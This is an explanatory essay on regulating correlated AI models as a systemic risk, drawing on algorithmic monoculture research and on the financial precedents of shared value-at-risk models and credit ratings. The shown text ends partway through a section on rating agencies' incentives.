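# Regulating correlated AI models as a source of systemic risk

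## How separate AI systems come to fail together

AI systems that belong to different organisations can fail at the same time and in the same way. *Correlated failures* occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The simplest cause is that the organisations all use the same AI model, but different models can also make the same mistakes or react in the same way. A hundred small failures in one afternoon can stop a payment system, even if they would only be a nuisance when spread over a year. Financial regulators faced a version of this problem long before modern AI, when banks relied on the same risk models and credit ratings, and much of the evidence about remedies comes from those regulators.

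A *provider* is a company that develops an AI model and supplies it to others. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model in its own decisions or services, such as a bank that scores loan applications or an employer that sorts CVs. Many of the products that deployers buy are built on a *base model*, a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which other companies adapt for narrower work. Few organisations build their own. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that the most powerful models require so much capital that they are economical only at very large scale, so financial firms generally use outside suppliers.

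Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). That figure does not measure *model homogeneity*, the degree to which deployers use the same model or models that behave alike. Counting brand names would not measure it either, because two banks using competing vendors' products may still depend on the same underlying model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines "algorithmic monoculture" broadly enough to include systems that merely share components, such as a dataset or a base model.

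### Three ways to be linked

The simplest way for separate AI systems to fail together, and one that is easy to notice, is for a service that many organisations share to stop working. The Bank of England describes a scenario in which an outage at one or several widely used models leaves many firms unable to make time-critical payments. A family due to complete on a house, for example, could find that its bank cannot send the money and the seller's bank cannot receive it. The precedent is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024, which interrupted banking and payments, among many other services. CrowdStrike's product was not a base model, but many organisations depended on it in the same way.

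A link through decisions is much harder to see, because the service runs normally while its errors fall on the same people or cases everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Each employer saw only its own rejection, so only Behm could see the pattern. The same pattern can occur without a single vendor. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that researchers who compared commercial models for text, images and speech found people whom every available model got wrong.

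AI systems linked by behaviour can fail together even when none of them makes an error. Suppose an accident blocks a main road and every driver's navigation app proposes the same side street. The advice is good for any one driver, but the side street jams when they all take it. Similarly, many trading systems can interpret a signal the same way and sell at the same time. The Brussels Times reported that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in October 2026 that firms relying on similar models could react alike.

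These links require different kinds of separation. A second supplier protects a bank against an outage at its main one, but doesn't help if the second supplier's model rejects the same applicants or sells on the same news. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes between the risk from one widely used model and the risk from several models that fail together. Firms that use AI for quite different work can still have a risk in common if they depend on the same technology, an ECB study concluded in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

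### Sound firms in an unsound system

*Systemic risk* is the risk that disruption spreads widely enough to stop a whole system, such as finance, from working. (The EU's AI Act defines the term separately, for the most capable general-purpose models.) Not every correlated failure reaches that level. Behm was seriously wronged, but the labour market kept working.

The standard vocabulary for regulating such risk owes much to a speech by Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) distinguished two aims of regulation. *Microprudential* regulation tries to keep each institution from failing, mostly to protect its depositors. *Macroprudential* regulation tries to limit the damage to the economy when significant parts of the financial system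 fail together. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security separate and equal attention, while a macroprudential supervisor cares about the performance of the whole portfolio, and therefore about how the securities move in relation to each other.

Crockett had two objections to protecting the banking system by keeping every bank sound. Trying to prevent every failure protects too much, because an occasional bankruptcy does little harm and keeps other banks disciplined. It may also protect too little, because steps that are prudent for one bank can be ruinous when all banks take them. In a recession, for example, a bank naturally tightens its lending. If every bank does so, the recession deepens and the loans already on their books get worse. No supervisor would tell a particular bank to lend more freely for the good of the system,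 so supervising banks one at a time does not address the problem.

The same blind spot exists for AI. A supervisor can check that every bank has tested its model, keeps humans in charge of it and holds enough capital against its mistakes, and still not learn that the models fail on the same day. In a policy note that draws on their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues describe how AI could worsen familiar sources of financial crises. Uniform models give institutions common exposures, and similar reactions to a shock amplify the effects of debt. If a few providers supply a critical service, nobody can replace them quickly. The note does not estimate how likely any of these mechanisms is.

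### What averaging cannot remove

The macroprudential worry rests on some arithmetic. Suppose N models each estimate a quantity, such as the value of a share, and the market in effect averages their estimates. Each model's error has variance σ², which measures how widely the error is spread. Every pair of errors has correlation ρ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The covariance of any pair is then ρσ².

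To get the variance of the average error, add up the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances, then divide by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N²

Var(average) = σ²/N + ρσ² − ρσ²/N

Var(average) = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1−ρ)σ²/N shrinks as the number of models, N, grows. The term ρσ², the *risk floor*, does not contain N, so adding models does not reduce it.

If σ² is 1 and the errors of 100 models are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance of their average is 0.01. If ρ is 0.3, a correlation many people would call modest, the variance is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307, about thirty times as large. Adding more models hardly helps, since ten already bring the variance down to 0.37 and a million would only bring it to 0.3. Averaging 100 models with a correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces the variance about as much as averaging three independent ones.

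*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to trading by large language models and puts the floor at roughly half the variance of a single model. In its framework, the price moves each round by the average of all the traders' actions, so any variation that averaging doesn't cancel moves the price directly.

The formula has two limits. Variance measures scatter around a mean, so it does not capture an error that all the models make consistently, such as overvaluing every house by 5%. The formula also applies only when many outputs are combined into one, so it does not fit loan applications, because an applicant does not receive the average of ten lenders' decisions.

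### Ten lenders

A loan applicant is shut out only if every lender says no. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 10%.

If ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants and their errors are independent, a million such people who apply to all ten would almost certainly all get a loan. If the lenders share one model, all ten would reject the same 100,000 people, leaving them without a loan. The total number of wrongful rejections is about a million in both cases. Independent errors would affect roughly 65% of applicants at least once, while the shared model's errors would all fall on the same 10%. An examiner who audited any single lender would find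 a 10% error rate either way.

Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes, and owning separate models does not make their errors independent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines what happens when several decision-makers train on the same data. In its simplest case, a small group of qualified people is missing from the dataset. Suppose the group makes up one in a thousand of the population and the lenders all learn from the same thousand past cases. There is about a 37% chance that none of those cases comes from the group. If none does, every model lacks the evidence to tell these applicants apart from bad risks, and all of them may reject the same people. Retraining on the same records from a different random starting point does not supply the missing evidence. With three thousand records, the chance of missing the group would fall to about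 5%.

Hedden and Raghavan think this line of argument proves less than it seems to. If ten firms have one vacancy each and twelve people apply, two go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing one changes who is left out, but not how many. In their example with three candidates and two firms, where all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless under either arrangement. The ten-lender result differs only because each lender approves everyone above a fixed score, so separate models approve more people in total.

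The objection is arithmetically correct and strong for hiring. It is weaker for credit, because a bank that finds one more sound borrower can usually make one more loan, whereas a firm with one vacancy cannot hire two people. If lenders ration a fixed sum, the objection is strong there too. Applying the ten-lender figure to a real market therefore requires knowing whether places in that market are limited.

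### A better algorithm and worse hiring

The harms described so far come from mistakes, outages or crowding. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions without any shock, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can use a ranking from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm vendor. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but the vendor sends every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest candidate in its own ranking who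 is still available. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

If a firm's rival uses the algorithm and the firm hires first, it does best by using the algorithm too. If it hires second, the algorithm's top candidate is gone and the algorithm can offer only the runner-up, while the firm's own evaluator would give a less accurate but independent ranking. The firm must choose before it knows the order, so it has to weigh both cases. If the two were equally accurate, the firm would keep its evaluator because of that independence. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between them.

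The paradox appears at this point of indifference. When its rival uses the algorithm, a firm earns the same whether it adopts the algorithm too or keeps its human evaluator. But a firm with a human evaluator earns more if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms therefore do better when both use humans than when both use the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, yet both still end up worse off than if it had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess' paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can slow everyone down.

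The proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on that list. This makes an independent ranking valuable. The second condition is that the firm that hires later is better off, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Whether these conditions hold depends on how evaluators err. They always hold when there are three candidates and the errors follow a bell curve. They also hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place by a weighted draw from the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking makes no difference. For one type of noise with fifteen candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a firm can do better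 by copying its rival's ranking than by getting an equally accurate one of its own. The harm also requires an algorithm that is only moderately better than people, because a nearly perfect one would find the two best candidates.

The losses in the 2021 paper's worked examples are small. With two firms, welfare falls by about 4%, and with three, each firm gets a value of 0.551, compared with 0.552 using human evaluators. The paper also constructs cases where total welfare is negative, but only by allowing hires who cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that firms pursuing their own interests still achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, for any number of firms and algorithms, if no candidate has negative value and rankings put any two candidates in the right order more often than not.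 (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) This worst-case guarantee is not very comforting, but it does rule out a collapse in welfare under those conditions.

Firms may also behave less mechanically than the model assumes. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that welfare can improve drastically when firms act strategically on the shared ranking instead of just following it. Raghavan, writing with Hedden in 2026, still considers the loss of independent information a better objection to monoculture than exclusion. They add that a single algorithm combining many different ones could do as well as separate algorithms, if anyone could build it.

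A 4% loss alone would not justify much intervention, but the firms' incentives are more troubling. A firm that goes back to its own evaluator while its rival keeps the algorithm makes itself worse off, so the market does not correct the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that people may not notice the loss without a shock to draw attention to it.

### The measures under debate

Most discussion concerns three measures. Regulators could track who depends on which models and how often those models fail together. According to EconoTimes, the ECB study calls for better data on AI use. Regulators could also require firms, or those who test models, to use models that differ from one another. Or they could run stress tests to see what would happen if many systems stopped or erred on the same day. The Bank of England has raised the possibility of system-wide exercises on AI.

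## What regulators learned from banks' shared risk models and herding

Bank supervisors encountered the problem of shared models in the 1990s, when they began to let banks use their own statistical models to decide how much capital to hold. *Capital* is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, sets minimum capital standards, which its members write into their national rules.

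The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, required capital of at least 8% of a bank's *risk-weighted assets*. Supervisors gave each type of asset a weight, so a €100 million loan with a weight of 50% counted as €50 million and needed €4 million of capital. In 1996 the committee added a capital charge for losses from changes in market prices, such as exchange rates and share prices, and this time it let banks calculate the charge with their own models. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) presents that option as a response to the industry's request.

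### How value-at-risk set a bank's capital

The models estimated *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day VaR of €10 million at the 99% level should lose more than €10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the formula is short:

VaR = 2.33 × σ × position

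Here σ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns), and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst 1% of days. A €1 billion position with a daily volatility of 1% has a VaR of €23.3 million.

The 1996 rules required banks to calculate a ten-day VaR, which they could approximate by multiplying the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, or about €74 million in this example. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the past sixty business days. If volatility stays steady, the bank needs about €221 million of capital.

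Many banks complained that the multiplier of three was too high. The Basel Committee kept it because extreme price moves happen more often than a bell curve implies, volatility can change abruptly, and models have other weaknesses, such as ignoring trades within the day. These reasons all concerned possible errors in a single bank's model rather than what happens to prices when many banks act on their models at once.

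Basel II, the revised accord of 2004, extended the approach to lending. Banks with their supervisors' approval could set capital for loans using their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Other banks could use ratings from credit rating agencies.

### A forced-selling spiral

Suppose a bank limits its one-day VaR to €23.3 million and holds the €1 billion position above, putting it exactly at its limit. Bad news then doubles daily volatility to 2%, which doubles VaR to €46.6 million. The bank must sell half the position to return to its limit. Selling is prudent for a bank acting alone, as long as somebody else is willing to buy.

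Now suppose ten banks have the same position and the same limit, and assume, for illustration, that every €1 billion of forced sales adds 0.1 percentage points to daily volatility.

| Stage | Daily volatility | Position each bank can keep | New sales by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.0% | €1,000 million | none |
| After the news | 2.0% | €500 million | €5 billion |
| After the first sales | 2.5% | €400 million | €1 billion |
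| After the second sales | 2.6% | €385 million | €0.15 billion |

The process settles at a volatility of about 2.62%, with each bank holding €382 million. A single bank with this limit would settle at 2.05% and keep €488 million. With twenty identical banks, volatility would reach 3.41% and each could keep only €293 million. Adding banks makes the market less able to absorb sales because the new banks are selling too.

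The multiplier of three doesn't stop this. If VaR doubles, a bank whose capital only just covers its charge must halve its position, whatever the multiplier. A higher multiplier does leave the bank with more capital to absorb the losses.

The capital rule responded too slowly to cause such a spiral within days, because it required at least a year of price history. If volatility doubles for ten days out of 250, and all days count equally, measured volatility rises from 1% to only about 1.06%. The sixty-day average slowed the charge further. The spiral is more plausible under the limits that banks set for their own traders, which can react to the past few weeks or days.

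### The early warnings

In *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000), Avinash Persaud, then at State Street, a large American bank, argued that risk systems that respond to market prices make markets less safe once everyone uses them. He based the argument on *herding*, in which many participants take the same action at the same time because they imitate each other or react alike to the same signal. In a longer version, *Liquidity Black Holes* (2002), he gave reasons why herding can be sensible for each bank. Following better-informed traders is cheaper than doing the research, and a bank that makes a mistake alone may fail, whereas governments rescue banks that all make the same mistake.

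VaR also helps to form the herd. It makes markets that have recently been calm look safe, so banks crowd into them until their positions are dangerously concentrated. When volatility rises and nobody will buy the troubled asset, banks sell an unrelated one to reduce their VaR. The price of that asset then falls too, and banks that never owned the troubled asset also reach their VaR limits. Persaud thought this explained why the Asian crisis of the late 1990s spread between countries with few trade links but the same creditors.

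Persaud (2003) tested part of the argument in a second paper, *Liquidity Black Holes*, which used weekly futures data to check whether traders amplified price moves by buying after prices rose and selling after they fell. Persaud expected this pattern in currency markets, where a few large banks with similar risk systems did most of the trading, and expected it to be rarer in US government bonds, whose owners are much more varied. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 14 of 15 currency tests. It was never significantly positive for bonds, and in two of nine bond tests it was significantly negative, meaning that traders sold after prices rose and bought after they fell.

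The contrast supports the claim about diversity but not the claim that regulation was to blame, because traders who follow trends would produce the same pattern without any VaR limit. The currency effect was also present between 1992 and January 1997, before the Basel rules on internal models took effect, and its average statistical strength was slightly lower afterwards.

In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, written in answer to the Basel Committee's request for comments, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) objected that VaR models treat market risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect. But banks trade in response to volatility forecasts, and their trades change the volatility. This is *endogenous risk*, the part of risk that market participants create by reacting to events and to one another.

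In calm periods, market participants' reactions roughly cancel out because they have different goals. In a crisis, participants with similar models start to act alike. The models still rely on prices from before this change in behavior, so their estimates are least reliable in a crisis, when banks most need them.

Two of the response's signatories, Jón Daníelsson and Hyun Song Shin, had worked with Jean-Pierre Zigrand on a simulated market in which some traders tolerate more risk than others. Without VaR rules, the bolder traders buy when the more cautious ones sell. With VaR rules, the limits also bind the bolder traders, so prices fall further and take longer to recover. In some cases the market collapses when it would not have without the rules. The simulation shows that a safety rule can remove the buyers a market depends on, but not how often real limits bind so tightly.

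Daníelsson and colleagues also expected Basel II to be *procyclical*, meaning that it would amplify booms and recessions. In a boom, borrowers look safe, so banks need less capital and lend more. In a recession, the same loans look riskier and require more capital, just when the economy needs credit. In *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, Taylor and Goodhart (2004) described this as a possible drawback of measuring risk more accurately.

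### Long-Term Capital Management and the crisis of 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that borrowed heavily to profit from price differences between bonds. When Russia defaulted on its government bonds in August 1998, investors rushed into the safest assets, and LTCM's positions lost value. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how the losses led to margin calls (lenders' demands for more cash to back a loan). To raise the cash, funds sold assets that few people wanted, which pushed prices down further and led to more margin calls.

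A similar loop occurred in the currency market that October. According to Daníelsson and colleagues, banks, hedge funds and even ordinary companies had been borrowing yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. When the dollar weakened, it triggered their automatic sell orders at the same time, and the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days.

Both episodes fit the spiral, but neither is strong evidence that bank regulation caused it. LTCM was a hedge fund, so the Basel rules did not set its capital. Its immediate problem was debt that lenders could call in when prices fell. The 1987 stock market crash came a decade before the internal-models rule. Many institutions had used *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of selling share futures as prices fall, and they all tried to sell at once. Identical reactions and borrowed money are enough for a spiral, whether or not a regulator wrote the rule that triggers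 the selling.

### August 2007

The losses of quantitative funds in August 2007 are a closer parallel to AI, because computer models chose the trades and each firm had built its own. The funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should not have affected them. But some of the most consistently profitable funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month by mid-August.

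The funds would not disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing US shares and bet against the best-performing ones.

| Date in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

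The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility. That figure excludes the effect of borrowing, which multiplied real funds' losses. Over the whole week, the strategy lost only 0.43%, so a fund that sold on Wednesday or Thursday to control its risk made its losses permanent and missed part of Friday's recovery.

The rapid reversal suggests that the models' predictions about the shares had not suddenly become wrong. Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund or bank trading desk sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Funds with similar holdings lost money and cut their own positions, which spread the losses. These funds were already fragile because competition had reduced returns, so they had to borrow more to earn what their investors expected. The simulated strategy's average daily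 return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007.

Khandani and Lo stressed that their evidence was indirect and their explanation tentative. In a follow-up using transactions data, they placed the main wave of selling between the market's opening and 1 pm on Monday 6 August. They also found signs that market makers began withdrawing on 8 August. That weakens an explanation based only on models, since the losses also depended on who was willing to take the other side of the trades.

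The episode also counts against one of Persaud's remedies. He wanted to leave hedge funds lightly regulated so that they could buy while banks were forced to sell, though he admitted that they would sometimes join the herd. In August 2007 the hedge funds were themselves herding. The failure was severe and correlated, but it was not systemic, because their losses that week hardly spread to other kinds of hedge fund.

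### What the repairs do about sameness

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee rewrote its standards as Basel III. It attributes the banks' weakness mainly to too much debt and too little cash, along with poor governance and bad incentives. It does not list shared risk models as a cause. Unsurprisingly, the main reforms do not require banks to measure risk differently from one another, though they do indirectly affect how similar banks are.

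The leverage ratio requires a bank's core capital to be at least 3% of its total exposures, regardless of how risky they are according to its model. A rise in volatility does not change the requirement, so it does not force sales as it does under a VaR limit. Losses can still force sales, however. If a bank with €100 billion of exposures and €3 billion of capital loses €0.5 billion, its remaining capital can support only about €83 billion of exposures, so it must raise capital or sell some €16 billion of assets. The ratio works mainly by limiting how much banks borrow in the first place.

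The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) sets the floor at 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets calculated with the supervisors' standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The floor protects against overly optimistic models, but it ties banks with very different models to the same formula. If the formula underestimates the risk of an asset, they can all end up with too little capital against it.

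**The countercyclical buffer** requires banks to build up extra capital during credit booms, which supervisors can release in a downturn. This gives banks room to take losses without all having to sell or stop lending, but it doesn't make their models any less similar. Its weakness is that it is hard to time. Daníelsson and colleagues warned in 2001 that adjusting capital to the business cycle is difficult because nobody can reliably predict the cycle.

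**Expected shortfall** replaced VaR in the new market-risk rules. It is the average loss across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%, whereas VaR is only the cut-off where those outcomes begin. Suppose an investment has a 0.9% chance of losing €1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Its 99% expected shortfall is €0.9 million, the average over the worst 1% of outcomes. A bank can no longer hide a large risk just beyond the cut-off, a loophole that Daníelsson and colleagues had pointed out.

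Switching from value-at-risk to expected shortfall does nothing about the spiral, though. The new rules use a 97.5% level, which for a bell curve gives 2.34σ, almost the same as the old 2.33σ. If volatility doubles, so does expected shortfall. Banks now also base the calculation on twelve months of market stress, which probably helps more because it makes the requirement depend less on current market conditions.

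### When regulators found too much variety

Supervisors found that banks' models gave different results for the same positions, although the critics had worried that the models were too similar. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), fifteen banks calculated the capital needed for the same test portfolio of trading positions, and their answers varied considerably. The Committee's *Second report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets* (2013) used more realistic positions and again found significant variation, which typically grew with the complexity of the trade. The Committee cautioned that test portfolios show potential rather than actual differences between banks' results.

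Results for lending were similar. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) drew on data from more than 100 large banks, 32 of which also took part in a comparison of specific exposures. Average risk weights varied considerably among banks. Some variation is legitimate, since one bank's borrowers may be safer than another's, but the Basel Committee concluded in 2017 that differences in risk could not explain all of it.

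Supervisors had good reason to dislike differences between banks' risk models. A bank can pay out more to shareholders if its model makes its assets look safer, so the errors are unlikely to be innocent or to cancel out. Investors also cannot tell a strong bank from one with an optimistic model if banks' capital ratios aren't comparable. Besides introducing the output floor, the 2017 reforms set minimum values for some of the estimates banks feed into their models. They also withdrew the most flexible modelling option for loans to large companies and financial institutions, and ended the use of internal models for *operational risk*, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems.

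GlobalCapital criticized the changes in *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, pointing out that national supervisors could already reject a model they did not believe, and that they learned about a bank's assumptions by examining its model. Supervisors lose some of that information when a prescribed estimate replaces the bank's own.

### Different numbers, same reaction

Both complaints can be true, because models that give different estimates can still make banks sell at the same time. Suppose two banks hold the same portfolio. One bank's model estimates its VaR at €20 million and the other's at €40 million. If volatility doubles, both estimates double, and if each bank was already at its own VaR limit, both must sell half the portfolio. The 2013 studies compared the size of banks' estimates, so they cannot show whether the banks would have sold together.

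That sort of variety offers little protection against herding. Participants who don't need to sell, or who even want to buy, do protect a market. A bank using only half its VaR limit can keep its whole position when volatility doubles. A pension fund that won't need its money for thirty years can ignore a bad month if its risk rules allow it.

Persaud therefore suggested that regulators approve several risk systems designed for different kinds of investor. A long-term investor's system would give less weight to recent volatility, and official approval would make it easier for a fund manager to defend an unusual choice to trustees. He later called for ["high and diverse standards"](Persaud) in place of high and common ones.

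That idea conflicts with comparability. If each bank may choose its own method, a supervisor who sees an unusually low figure cannot easily tell whether it reflects independent judgement or an attempt to save capital. A common method makes such attempts easier to detect, but gives all banks the same blind spots and the same signals to sell. According to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, the Basel Committee has been looking since 2011 for the right balance between risk sensitivity, simplicity and comparability, a list that does not include diversity.

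The conflict is less severe if supervisors use a common formula to compare banks and set a minimum, while banks use different systems to decide when to trade. This works only if the minimum is rarely the binding constraint, because once many banks are close to it, the common formula determines which of them must sell.

### What carries over to AI

Quantitative funds guarded their methods closely, but by August 2007 they had overlapping holdings because they learned from similar data and pursued similar profits. This suggests that buying or building separate models is not enough to keep firms from taking similar positions. Daníelsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats the August 2007 episode as a precedent for financial firms that rely on the same few AI models. Daníelsson (2024), in *AI and Systemic Risk*, had already recommended model diversity as a remedy.

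The spiral carries over only where one firm's action changes the conditions that other firms react to. This happens in trading and in decisions about whether to keep lending to a troubled bank. It mostly does not happen in hiring, because one employer's algorithm rejecting an applicant does not usually make the next employer's algorithm stricter. The harm in hiring comes from the error the algorithms share, so measures that slow down a chain reaction would not help the applicant.

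AI models are also harder to predict than VaR limits. Anyone who knows a bank's limit and position can calculate how much it must sell if volatility doubles, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, whose response to a rare crisis may differ from anything in its tests. Daníelsson notes that an AI system managing a bank's cash might calm a crisis by holding its position or buying, but he expects shared models to make it more likely that banks rush to sell at the same time. He also regards humans as more varied and therefore more stabilising, though the crowded dollar trades of 1998 are a reason not to rely on that too heavily.

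Supervisors could check the results of VaR models against their own standard formula, but they may lack such a check on AI if they use the same models as the banks. Daníelsson warns that such a supervisor would share the banks' blind spots and could mistake everyone's agreement for evidence. Regulators also had more control over the spread of VaR, since they had written it into their rules and could remove it. Changing a capital formula would not stop firms from choosing the same leading AI models, because few companies can afford to build such models.

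Extra capital, the main remedy in banking, has a narrower use with shared AI models. It can absorb losses from bad trades or loans, but it cannot restart a model that has stopped working. In 2001, Daníelsson and colleagues argued against requiring capital for operational risk, partly because a breakdown at one bank would rarely spread to others. That assumption was reasonable when each bank ran its own systems, but it fails when hundreds of banks send payments through software that depends on the same model.

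## What regulators learned from relying on credit ratings

Credit ratings are a closer precedent for shared AI models than value-at-risk models are, because banks ran their own value-at-risk models. With ratings, regulators wrote the opinions of a few outside companies into their rules, so one company's mistake could affect every firm that followed those rules. Many deployers of shared AI models similarly depend on a judgement that they buy and cannot easily check.

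A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, or a particular bond is to pay out. S&P and Fitch use grades from AAA ("triple-A") down to D, for default. Grades of BBB− or higher count as *investment grade*, and traders call anything lower *junk*. Each step on the scale, such as from A to A−, is a *notch*.

### How a few agencies became part of the rules

In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, but it counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified (Congressional Research Service, *Credit Rating Agencies*, 2024). The SEC never defined "nationally recognized" and added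 only four more agencies by 2000.

Similarly, under Basel II's standardised approach, the capital a bank had to hold against a *securitisation*, a bond backed by a pool of loans, depended on the bond's rating.

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million holding |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | €1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | €4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 100% | €8 million |
| BB+ to BB− | 350% | €28 million |

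Suppose fifty banks each hold €100 million of the same triple-A bond. Together they need €80 million of capital for it. If the agencies cut the bond to BB, the banks need €1.4 billion, although their holdings have not changed. Banks that are short of capital must sell, and most of the likely buyers are subject to the same capital rules. Insurers and pension funds that may hold only investment-grade bonds have to sell too.

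In 2001, US bank regulators adopted a scale that tied capital requirements for securitisations to credit ratings. Basel II had a similar scale, but it took effect in Europe only in 2007 and 2008, too late to explain why banks bought so many mortgage securities.

### The mortgage securities that failed together

Banks sold mortgages to investors by pooling thousands of loans and issuing bonds, called *tranches*, that took losses in a fixed order. The junior tranches protected the senior ones by taking the first losses. A senior tranche's rating therefore depended heavily on whether the mortgages would default together.

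In a hypothetical pool of 100 equal mortgages, each mortgage has a 5% chance of default, and a default loses the whole loan. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. Each mortgage has a 32% chance of default if they fall and a 2% chance if they don't. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the senior tranche now has about a 10% chance of a loss. The correlation between any two defaults is only 0.17.

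The agencies assumed some correlation between defaults, but far too little. Their data came from decades in which US house prices had never fallen nationwide. Banks then pooled the junior tranches of many securitisations into *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs) and divided these into tranches again. The agencies rated most of these new bonds triple-A because they assumed separate mortgage pools were unlikely to fail together.

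The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006, and had cut 73% to junk.

Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that private US mortgage securities originally rated triple-A had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013, though later issues did worse. They doubt that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis. Their finding seriously challenges the usual story, but it doesn't show that the rules relying on ratings were sound, because a downgrade raises a bank's capital requirement the same day, whether or not the losses ever arrive.

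### Who paid for the ratings

Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In the early 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead, at about the time that cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share ratings (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). An issuer wants a high rating because it lowers the cost of borrowing. By early 2007, securitisations and similar products reportedly brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service.

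Suppose one agency gives a triple-A rating only if junior tranches make up at least 20% of the pool, while another accepts 15%. On a $1 billion pool, the stricter agency lets the bank sell $800 million of triple-A bonds and the more lenient one $850 million, so the bank has a reason to hire the more lenient agency. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality" in this way.

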